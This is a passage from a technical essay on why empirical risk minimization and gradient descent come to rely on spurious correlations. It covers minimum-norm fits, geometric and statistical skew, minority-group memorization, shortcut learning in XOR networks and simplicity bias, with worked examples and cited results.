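For linear models, we can work out which solution that is. In least-squares regression with more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors $w$ can fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts at $w=0$ only adds multiples of the training inputs to $w$, so it ends at an exact fit that is a combination of those inputs. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every training input, which can only make $w$ longer. Gradient descent therefore finds the exact fit with the smallest norm $\|w\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

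Something similar happens in classification. With labels $y_i=\pm 1$, the max-margin classifier is the smallest $w$ that gives every training example a margin $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ of at least 1. If some linear rule separates the training data, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss approaches this classifier, although it may take an extremely long time, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) recount in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

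Keeping the norm of the weights small means relying more on features that can produce the label with a small weight. Suppose one feature equals the label and another equals ten times the label. The exact fit with the smallest norm gives them weights of about 0.01 and 0.099, so the larger feature supplies 99% of the prediction.

Arjovsky suspects that large models pick up spurious correlations mainly for this reason, because recognizing the local texture of grass takes much less capacity than recognizing the overall shape of a cow. This is a conjecture about deep networks, and nobody has an equally simple description of the solution that training finds for them.

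### Irma's linear example

In the dialogue, Irma illustrates the problem with an extreme case:

$$Y=10^6\,\alpha_1\cdot X_1,\qquad X_2=10^6\,e\,Y\,\alpha_2.$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are vectors of length 1, and $e$ is 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other. There are $n$ examples and $2n$ inputs, which we take to be $n$ core inputs in $X_1$ and $n$ spurious inputs in $X_2$. The core inputs determine the label in every environment, so the conditional distribution of the label given the inputs is stable and a linear model is well-specified.

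Start with the environment $e=1$ alone. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ takes the weights $10^6\alpha_1$, with a norm of one million. Predicting it from $X_2$ takes the weights $10^{-6}\alpha_2$, with a norm of one millionth. If $X_2$ supplies a share $u$ of the prediction and $X_1$ supplies the rest, the squared norm is

$$10^{12}(1-u)^2+10^{-12}u^2.$$

The minimum is at $1-u\approx10^{-24}$, so the smallest exact fit effectively ignores $X_1$. In an environment with $e=10$ its predictions are ten times too large, and with $e=-1$ they have the wrong sign. More examples from the first environment would not help, because $X_2$ always equals $10^6Y\alpha_2$ there.

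When the two environments are pooled, no single weight on $X_2$ reproduces $Y$, because the weight needed is $10^{-6}$ in the first environment and $10^{-7}$ in the second. If the weight on $X_2$ is $u\cdot10^{-6}$, then $X_1$ must supply $(1-u)Y$ in the first environment and $(1-10u)Y$ in the second. With $n$ examples from each environment, fitting the first set requires weights of $(1-u)\,10^6\alpha_1$ on $X_1$, and fitting the second requires $(1-10u)\,10^6\alpha_1$. These are equal only if $u=0$, so ERM has to use the core inputs, however large the weights they need.

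If there are only $n$ examples in total, many values of $u$ allow an exact fit, but using $X_2$ barely reduces the size of the fit. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 independent, normally distributed core inputs, $u$ is typically below 0.001 in the smallest exact fit. Irma's conclusion that training would exploit the spurious correlation is therefore right for a single environment but mostly wrong for the pooled data she describes.

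Her conclusion is right again when the core inputs far outnumber the examples. Suppose there are 100,000 core inputs and 1,000 examples, half from each environment. The core inputs of any two examples are then nearly perpendicular, so the weights on $X_1$ can correct each example separately. Each correction adds to the squared norm of these weights in proportion to its own square. Keeping that norm as small as possible means minimizing $(1-u)^2+(1-10u)^2$, which gives $X_2$ a weight of $u=11/101\approx0.11$. Least squares would choose the same weight if $X_2$ were the only input.

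The corrections fit the training examples but contribute almost nothing to predictions on new ones. The prediction for a new example is about $0.11Y$ when $e=1$, $1.09Y$ when $e=10$ and $-1.09Y$ when $e=-10$. The training error is zero, yet the model does badly even on new examples from its first training environment.

### Geometric skew

In Irma's example, the model needs only small weights to use the spurious inputs because their values are very large. Nagarajan and colleagues show that a max-margin classifier can also rely on a spurious feature of ordinary size, even when a linear rule based on the core features makes no errors.

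Unequal group sizes don't by themselves push the max-margin classifier toward the background. Let the core feature equal the label, and let the background be $+1$ or $-1$, usually matching the label. A majority example requires $w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}}\ge1$ and a minority example requires $w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}}\ge1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $w_{\text{core}}=1$ and $w_{\text{sp}}=0$, even with one minority example in a million.

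The result changes for real images, which vary within each group. On MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual examples, which are harder to fit. Fitting a small minority group therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set, a gap they call a geometric skew.

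Let $M$ be the smallest norm that gives every minority example a margin of at least 1 using core features alone, let $N$ be the same quantity for the whole training set, and let $r=M/N$. For a background feature of size 1, their simplified theorem states that

$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\;w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

The upper bound follows from the minority examples. The background lowers their margin by $w_{\text{sp}}$, so the core features must give them a margin of at least $1+w_{\text{sp}}$, which requires a norm of at least $(1+w_{\text{sp}})M$. The max-margin classifier has a norm of at most $N$, since a classifier that ignores the background can achieve that norm. So $(1+w_{\text{sp}})M\le N$.

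For the lower bound, consider a classifier that puts a weight of 1 on the background and doubles the core weights that fit the minority. The background gives the majority examples a margin of 1. For the minority examples, the core features contribute 2 and the background takes away 1. The norm of this shortcut classifier is $\sqrt{1+4M^2}$, so the max-margin classifier's norm is no larger. If its weight on the background is $w_{\text{sp}}$, its core features must still supply a margin of $1-w_{\text{sp}}$ on the whole training set, at a norm of at least $(1-w_{\text{sp}})N$. Combining the two gives

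$$w_{\text{sp}}\ge1-\sqrt{4r^2+\frac1{N^2}}.$$

For large $N$ this is close to $1-2r$, which is stricter than the simplified version. The argument assumes that the core weights fitted to the minority don't misclassify majority examples. Nagarajan and colleagues report that adding this requirement barely changes the norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The full theorem also requires the norm needed to fit the minority to be less than about half the norm needed to fit the majority, which rules out a negative $w_{\text{sp}}$.

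Flipping the background of a majority example lowers its margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$. The table shows the effect on an example that starts with a margin of 1.

| Norm ratio $r$ | Lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ | Upper bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ | Margin after the background flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 24 | at most −0.2, so the prediction is wrong |
| 0.9 | negative, so no information | 0.11 | at least 0.78, so the prediction stays right |

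Nagarajan and colleagues added a spurious feature to MNIST and reversed its correlation with the label at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation grew stronger. In another experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. A deep network's accuracy fell by at least 20% on test pictures that were all greenish. They trace this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels, so a feature can be spurious even if nobody looking at the pictures would notice it.

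When there are many weak spurious features, a sample can also contain no minority examples at all. Suppose a picture has 400 such features, each of which independently agrees with the label 60% of the time. A majority vote over them is wrong for about 3 pictures in 100,000, so a sample of 1,000 has a 97% chance of containing no picture that the vote misclassifies. The vote then has zero training error, even though every combination of features is possible under the training distribution. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier gives weight to such features when there are enough of them. If each feature agrees with the label only 40% of the time at test time, the vote is almost always wrong.

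### Larger models and minority groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how model size affects minority groups in two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. According to *FairDropout* (2025), blond men make up 1% of the training faces. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land.

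For their main experiments, Sagawa and colleagues divided each example's loss in the ERM objective by its group's share of the data, which gives all four groups equal total weight. On CelebA they varied the width of a convolutional network. On Waterbirds they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network and varied the number of combinations. They also trained models of every size with plain ERM.

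| Training | Worst-group error on CelebA | Worst-group error on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Minority upweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Minority upweighted, overparameterized | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Plain ERM, any size | over 50% | about 44% |

Larger models had lower average error throughout, and the best plain ERM models had average errors of 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. Increasing model size therefore removed the benefit of upweighting rather than making a good ERM model bad. The large upweighted models did about as badly as plain ERM.

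The max-margin classifier must have a margin of at least 1 on every training example, and multiplying an example's loss by ten doesn't change that requirement. So once a model can fit every training example, weighted and unweighted training approach the same solution. A small model can't fit them all, so the weights determine which errors it makes. The best small CelebA model still had an error rate of 12.4% on its worst training group.

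Sagawa and colleagues explain which features a model uses by how much it has to memorize. A model memorizes a training example when it fits it through patterns that don't carry over to new examples, such as the example's particular noise. In one of their simulations, 300 of the 3,000 training examples are minority examples. The spurious features indicate the spurious attribute almost perfectly, while the core features are so noisy that a rule based on the core features misclassifies about 16% of examples. A model that uses the spurious features therefore has to memorize the 300 minority examples, whereas one that uses the core features has to memorize about 480 examples across all groups. Memorizing an example adds to the norm, so the solution with the smallest norm uses the spurious features.

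They prove a version of this for linear models with many noise inputs. If fewer than about one example in 2,000 belongs to the minority, and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds.

The simulation is less useful for explaining why plain ERM fails, because its core features don't determine the label. Even with unlimited data, the best rule for the training distribution combines core and spurious features. The spurious attribute multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by nine, and for a typical minority example this slightly outweighs the evidence from the core features. The best rule has an average error of 7% but is wrong on 54% of minority examples. Plain ERM did about as badly, with a worst-group error of at least 48% at every size. As with Colored MNIST, reversing the correlation would change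 $P(Y\mid X)$, so a lack of data isn't the main problem in the simulation. This explanation is less plausible for CelebA, because hair color is usually visible in a photograph.

### Throwing away majority examples

If ERM relies on spurious features because doing so requires less memorization, then discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size should help. In the simulation, this would leave 300 minority and 300 majority examples. A model that uses the core features would then have to memorize about 95 of these 600 examples, while one that uses the spurious features would still have to memorize 300.

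Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, using only 3.4% of the training data. An overparameterized network trained by ERM on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the 25.6% of the best upweighted model. But its average error was 11.1%, considerably higher than the 4.6% for plain ERM on all the data. The method also requires group labels.

Standard bounds can't explain why discarding data helps, because they cover every classifier that fits the sample and become weaker as the sample shrinks. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) instead studies the max-margin classifier, which training approaches. Its boundary lies midway between the two classes' closest points, so it depends on extreme examples, and larger samples contain more extreme ones.

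Suppose one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, both normally distributed along a line with standard deviation 1. On average, the farthest point on one side of the larger class lies about 3.9 from the class mean, compared with 2.5 for the smaller class. The boundary therefore shifts by about 0.7 toward the smaller class, and more new examples from that class fall on the wrong side. Reducing the larger class to 100 examples removes the average shift. With the original class sizes, if each class were spread evenly within one unit of its mean, both samples would nearly reach the edge and the shift would be only about 0.01.

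When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts toward the spurious feature instead of shifting. Subsampling then helps for data with tails, such as normally distributed data, and makes no difference for uniform data. The same reasoning may explain why the norms that Nagarajan and colleagues measured grow with the sample. A larger sample contains more extreme points, which leave a narrower gap between the classes, and a narrower gap requires larger weights.

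A more recent method, from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), chooses the subset without knowing the groups. It trains one model to pick up the spurious features and a second to learn what the first missed, then uses both models' losses to score how difficult each example's spurious and core features are. Training with plain ERM on 10% of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. So the choice of examples can matter more than their number, although the method still needs the full dataset to make that choice.

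### How much of the failure is memorization?

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of memorization by training models with and without noise that they could memorize. In their simulation, the background agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was five times as large as the core feature. When the inputs also contained noise unique to each example, ERM relied on the background and used the noise to fit the minority of examples where the background disagreed with the label. Without that noise, it ended up relying on the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. They prove the same contrast for linear models as the number of examples grows, provided that the noise has many more dimensions than the logarithm of the sample size.

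On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the model's confidence in an example's correct label depends on having that example in the training set. The dependence was greater for minority examples, as the memorization account predicts. Memorization isn't always harmful, though. They also give a regression example in which a model uses details of individual examples to fit label noise and still predicts new examples well, because it learned the true relation first.

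*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy by group for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with plain ERM.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 69.6% | 57.0% |

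Accuracy falls by 12 to 13 points between training and test for the minority groups, and by about 1 point or less for the majority groups. Memorization would produce this gap. But the network already misclassifies about half of the landbirds on water in its training set, so most of its failure on that group must have another cause. Memorization is a better explanation when a model reaches zero training error, as the largest models of Sagawa and colleagues did.

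You et al. also looked for where in the network memorization happens. When they set at most three channels to zero, training accuracy changed by as much as 11.96 points on a minority group, but by no more than 2.15 points on a majority group. They conclude that the network memorizes minority examples in a few channels. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable when they altered these channels. This favors their interpretation over the possibility that many minority examples lie close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the prediction.

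Reliance on spurious features can also arise without anything like memorizing a minority group. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze linear regression in which the label depends only on the core inputs, apart from noise. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, the least-squares solution is

$$\hat w=w^*+(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon,$$

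where $w^*$ holds the true weights, $Z$ the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ the label noise. The true weights on the spurious inputs are zero and the noise averages to zero, so on average the model learns no spurious correlation, however strongly the two kinds of inputs are correlated.

A ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the average loss, changes this. Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and with correlation $\rho$ between them, and let the label equal the core feature. With unlimited data, the weight on the spurious feature is

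$$w_{\text{sp}}=\frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

When the correlation between the two features is $\rho=0.9$, the weight on the spurious feature is zero without a penalty, 0.02 at $\lambda=0.004$ and 0.13 at $\lambda=0.04$. The penalty increases this weight because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller norm than putting all of it on one.

Bombari and Mondelli then show that an overparameterized model can behave as if it had such a penalty even when nobody adds one. Their model is a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. With $d$ core inputs, $d$ spurious inputs and $n$ examples, a very wide network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

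$$\tilde\lambda=2c\,\frac dn,$$

where $c$ depends on the network's activation function and is about 0.1 for the common choice tanh. With 400 core inputs and 2,000 examples, the hidden penalty is about 0.04. Ten times as many examples would reduce it to 0.004, whereas making the network wider would not reduce it at all.

Ordinary validation is unlikely to reveal the problem, because relying on spurious features helps as long as the correlation holds. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per input, the ridge penalty with the lowest error on new data from the training distribution lies in a range where the model's reliance on spurious features is positive and still increases with the penalty.

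### How much data is enough?

The number of minority examples matters more than the total. When labels contain no noise, the earlier bound for models without training errors also applies within a single group, with the number of minority examples in place of $n$. For a million models and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% on the minority takes about 1,700 minority examples. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the training set needs about 170,000 examples. The guarantee holds for whichever zero-error model training finds. For a large network, the bound again requires too much data to be useful, since even guaranteeing an error rate below 100% takes about 22 minority examples for every 32-bit weight. Networks usually need far fewer because training doesn't produce the worst model that fits the data.

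For linear problems like Irma's, Arjovsky estimates that the number of examples only has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. This agrees with the calculation above, where $n$ examples from each environment were enough for $n$ core inputs.

Arjovsky adds that some nonlinear problems could require exponentially many examples. Suppose the inputs fall into many separate clusters, or modes, whose frequencies follow a power law, so a few are common and most are very rare. For instance, 20 yes-or-no attributes might define about a million kinds of pictures, with the $k$-th most common kind having a frequency of about $0.61/k^2$. Seeing the rarest kind once would then take about 1.8 trillion pictures on average, and each additional attribute would quadruple that number.

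Most of these kinds hardly affect the average error. After 10,000 pictures, the kinds that have not appeared make up about 0.7% of the distribution, and after a million, about 0.07%. A model could therefore do very well on an ordinary test set without having seen most kinds of pictures. The unseen kinds become a serious problem when a new environment makes them common.

These numbers would matter less if learning about one kind of picture also helped with others. For example, a network that has learned the shape of a cow from common scenes doesn't need to see a cow against every background. Arjovsky leaves open which assumptions about real problems would determine how much data ERM needs, and how much less a method that searches for stable relations might need.

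## Does the training algorithm add a failure of its own?

The proof that ERM still works when the inputs change applies to the exact minimizer of the training risk. Real training uses a finite number of steps of gradient descent, each of which moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On data that a linear rule can separate, cross-entropy has no minimizer, because the loss keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow. The trained model therefore depends on when gradient descent stops as well as on where it is heading.

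Nagarajan and colleagues show that if gradient descent stops before it converges, the classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when the eventual solution would not. They call the cause a statistical skew, which slows convergence to the max-margin classifier. A geometric skew instead makes the max-margin classifier itself rely on the spurious feature.

### A worked example with four points

Reduce the cow and camel problem to two numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature equals $y$, and the spurious feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. As shown earlier, the max-margin classifier for these four points puts no weight on the spurious feature. The exponential loss, $e^{-yf(x)}$, behaves much like cross-entropy and allows an exact solution. A majority example has margin $w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}}$ and a minority example has margin $w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}}$,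 so the average loss is

$$L=p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}})}+(1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}})}.$$

With very small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of $L$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot w_{\text{core}}&=p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}})}+(1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}})},\\
\dot w_{\text{sp}}&=p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}})}-(1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}})}.
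\end{aligned}$$

Adding and subtracting these equations separates the two margins. Write $a$ for the majority margin and $b$ for the minority margin. Then $\dot a=2p\,e^{-a}$ and $\dot b=2(1-p)\,e^{-b}$, which means that $e^a$ grows at the constant rate $2p$ and $e^b$ at the constant rate $2(1-p)$. Both weights start at zero, so $e^a=1+2pt$ and $e^b=1+2(1-p)t$ at time $t$. Half the sum of the margins gives the core weight, and half the difference gives the spurious weight:

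$$w_{\text{core}}=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big],\qquad w_{\text{sp}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

The table gives the values for $p=0.9$.

| Time $t$ | $w_{\text{core}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{core}}$ | Growth in the spurious feature that causes errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 5.8 times |
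| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 12 times |

The spurious weight never shrinks. At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first step is proportional to the average of $y$ times the input, which is 1 for the core feature and $2p-1=0.8$ for the spurious one. Later, the majority's lower loss per example offsets its larger size, and the spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln 9\approx1.10$. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight then falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically, and it would not reach 0.01 until about $t=10^{48}$.

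Even so, this classifier makes no mistakes on the four points. The minority margin, $\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$, is positive as soon as training starts, so reversing the correlation at test time causes no errors. The model is only less confident on the minority, whose loss is about nine times as high at $t=1{,}000$. Errors appear when the spurious feature is larger at test time than in training by the factors in the last column, which puts the inputs outside the training support. With real images, a weak core feature could have the same effect, for example if a rock hides most of the cow.

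Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that the core features determine the label and are distributed identically in the majority and minority groups, so there is no geometric skew. Let $\rho(t)$ be the spurious feature's contribution to the prediction, divided by the core features' contribution. For some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$\frac{c_1\,g(p)}{\ln t}\;\le\;\rho(t)\;\le\;\frac{c_2\,h(p)}{\ln t},$$

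where $h(p)=\ln p-\ln(1-p)$ is the log-odds that the spurious feature is right, and $g(p)=\ln(1+p)-\ln\big(1+\sqrt{p-p^2}\big)$.

Both bounds are zero when $p=\tfrac12$ and increase with $p$. A stronger spurious correlation therefore slows convergence, even though the limit is the same.

Convergence to the max-margin classifier is also slow in practice. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained only the final linear layer of networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. That layer had still not converged after ten times the usual number of steps.

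Oversampling the minority until the groups are equal removes a statistical skew, because then $p=\tfrac12$ and the spurious weight in the example stays at zero throughout training. Oversampling doesn't remove a geometric skew, which fits the earlier finding that upweighting stops helping large networks.

Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights that speeds up convergence. But in the four-point example, the penalty has to be extremely small. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the ratio at the exact minimum is still about 0.19, roughly what training without a penalty reaches by $t=1{,}000$.

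### Duplicating the majority

To test whether statistical skews harm neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data in which the groups differed only in frequency. They took 30,000 MNIST digits, labeled by whether the digit was below 5, and made two copies of each. They gave one copy a second image channel that matched the label and the other a channel that did not. In this control set of 60,000 images, the extra channel contains no information about the label.

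They then duplicated the agreeing images until there were ten for every disagreeing one. Exact duplicates add no constraint on the max-margin classifier, so the geometry of the data stays the same. Even so, a network trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable than the control network when the test images had a different correlation or a brighter second channel. The duplicated set was more than five times as large, so each pass took more steps. But extra steps should reduce a statistical skew, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

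A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with colored lines as the spurious feature, had the same outcome. But the control network, whose training data had neither kind of skew, was not fully robust to changes in the lines either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that deep networks also fail for other reasons.

### When the core feature is harder to learn

In the four-point example, the core feature is as easy to learn as the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a problem where the core feature is harder to learn. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive OR (XOR) of the first two, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal, so neither coordinate predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a minority $q$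 of examples. The other coordinates are random noise.

The model is a two-layer network of $k$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the standard ReLU activation function. The class is well-specified, because the label equals $\tfrac12\big(|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|\big)$ and two neurons can compute each absolute value. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot gain anything by memorizing minority examples, and memorization therefore can't explain a failure here.

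The analysis divides training into three phases:

- Phase Ia is very short. In every neuron, the weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the output weight $a_j$, after which the two weights reinforce each other.
- In phase Ib, the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal can also grow exponentially, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the shortcut.
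- Phase II takes up most of training. The network now classifies majority examples confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient. The shortcut weight grows more slowly, and the signal weights hardly grow at all.

The main theorem is that, after this period, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as $d$ grows. Earlier work had shown that the same kind of network learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, when the data contain no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this many examples is not enough when the shortcut is present. The theorem also covers networks with much smaller initial weights, which fail even though they are trained on far more data.

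The theorem requires an extreme correlation, with a minority share $q$ that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. Phase II needs this condition because the confidence of a network that relies only on the shortcut is limited to the log-odds that the shortcut is right, $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, or about 2.2 when $q=0.1$. Beyond this limit, the confident mistakes on minority examples outweigh the gains on the majority and push the shortcut weight back down. If $q$ shrinks fast enough, the network doesn't reach the limit during the period the theorem covers.

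With a constant minority share, the evidence is preliminary but more encouraging. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough minority, the shortcut weight rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, though it still had some neurons for the shortcut, separate from those for the signal.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for a simplified model with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has reached its limit, the signal weight grows exponentially at the rate

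$$R(q)=2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the signal weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut weight after about 18 units of time when the minority share is 10%, 84 when it is 1%, and 571 when it is 0.1%. In this simplified model, the shortcut delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it, though nobody has proved the same for the full network.

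An earlier theorem describes a similar race in an image-like setting. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study a two-layer convolutional network with a cubic activation function. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the data. The network learns the spurious feature first, and at that stage has barely learned the core feature, if

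$$\beta_c^3<\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1).$$

If 95% of examples belong to the majority, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be only about 4% stronger for this to happen. Each weight's growth rate is proportional to its square, so a small initial lead keeps widening. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even with unbalanced groups.

Fazla and Hashemi observed this order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they showed the network full images of landbirds on land, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. Its scores for the backgrounds converged much faster than its scores for the birds. They also prove, for a simplified model of early training, that a strong enough spurious feature initially makes the expected loss on minority examples higher than that of a coin flip. Doubling the size of the spurious feature in the four-point example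 has the same effect, because the first step then changes the minority margin in proportion to $1-0.8\times2^2=-2.2$, so the model starts out wrong on the minority.

These theorems by Deng and colleagues and by Fazla and Hashemi cover only early training, so they don't show that the core feature stays unlearned.

### Simplicity bias

Many researchers attribute shortcut learning to a simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions and features rather than complex ones. In the XOR problem, for example, the shortcut is linear and the signal is not.

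The best-known experiment is by Shah and colleagues (2020). *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their dataset, in which each image joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to classify every image, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph did not change their predictions, and neither larger networks nor ensembles helped.

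This result shows which feature networks rely on when the training data favors neither. The training set contains no 0 with a truck, so the problem has the same gap in support as the cows and camels example when two combinations are missing. The result doesn't show that networks rely on a simple feature when a complex one would lower the training loss.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also disputes the conclusion that networks ignore the photographs. When it keeps only the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis, it finds that networks are generally sensitive to the CIFAR half. A network's predictions may therefore depend on the digit alone even though its weights contain information about the photograph.

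*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides evidence for a stronger form of the bias. In image tasks that depend on texture, networks learned from a few low-frequency components, which describe broad variations in brightness, even though the many high-frequency components were more predictive. Networks did learn from the high-frequency components when the low-frequency ones were absent, so they were capable of using the better features. The proposed mechanism resembles phase II of the XOR problem, because networks learn the simple features first, and this shrinks the gradients for the complex ones.

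Simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation, because the two features in the four-point example are equally simple and gradient descent still gives weight to the spurious one. "Simple" can also mean linear, low in frequency, large in variance or short to describe, and a feature can be simple in one sense but not in another. Unless researchers choose a measure in advance, they can describe whichever feature the network used as the simple one.

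It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts research that found a simplicity bias in networks with random weights and traced it to activation functions such as ReLU. If so, the architecture would favor shortcuts even before gradient descent begins. The algorithm's settings also seem to matter, since *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links larger steps to less reliance on spurious features.

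The bias can also help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments in which a stronger preference for simple functions improved performance on images, and argues that the role of the bias differs between tasks.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when it helps. They treat learning as compression, where the best model minimizes

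$$\text{bits needed to describe the model}+N\times\text{excess bits per label},$$

and $N$ is the number of training examples. Suppose a shape model takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a background model but predicts every label. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background model needs about 0.47 extra bits per label. The shape model then becomes the better choice at about 21,000 examples. If the background agrees 99% of the time, the change comes at about 124,000.

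The theory also predicts that too much data can do harm. A still more complex model might recognize the environment from small details and use them to improve its predictions. With little data, these details save fewer bits than it takes to describe them. With enough data they save more, and the model may then fail in a new environment. As with the color in Colored MNIST, this happens only if the core features leave some uncertainty about the label.

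Marty and colleagues tested the compression theory on a version of Colored MNIST with an added watermark. The watermark's patterns depend on the environment and take many examples to learn. They report that neural networks switched from one feature to another in the same order as the best compressor. But the theory does not account for training time, and in the XOR problem the delay comes from the training dynamics.

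A more direct test is to remove the bias and see whether robustness improves. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) defines simple features as directions in which the inputs vary a lot. Its method, whitening, rescales the inputs so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. The paper applies whitening to linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the features of an existing network.

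In a simulation, the spurious feature was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. With fewer noise inputs than examples, whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100%. With more noise inputs than examples, it still did much better than plain ERM. Holstege and colleagues also report improvements on standard benchmarks, without using group labels. These results support the idea that linear classifiers rely on spurious features partly because of the features' scale.

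Whitening also removes the statistical skew from the four-point example. The two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the first step of ordinary gradient descent points in the direction $(1,\,0.8)$. After whitening, the same step in the original coordinates is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

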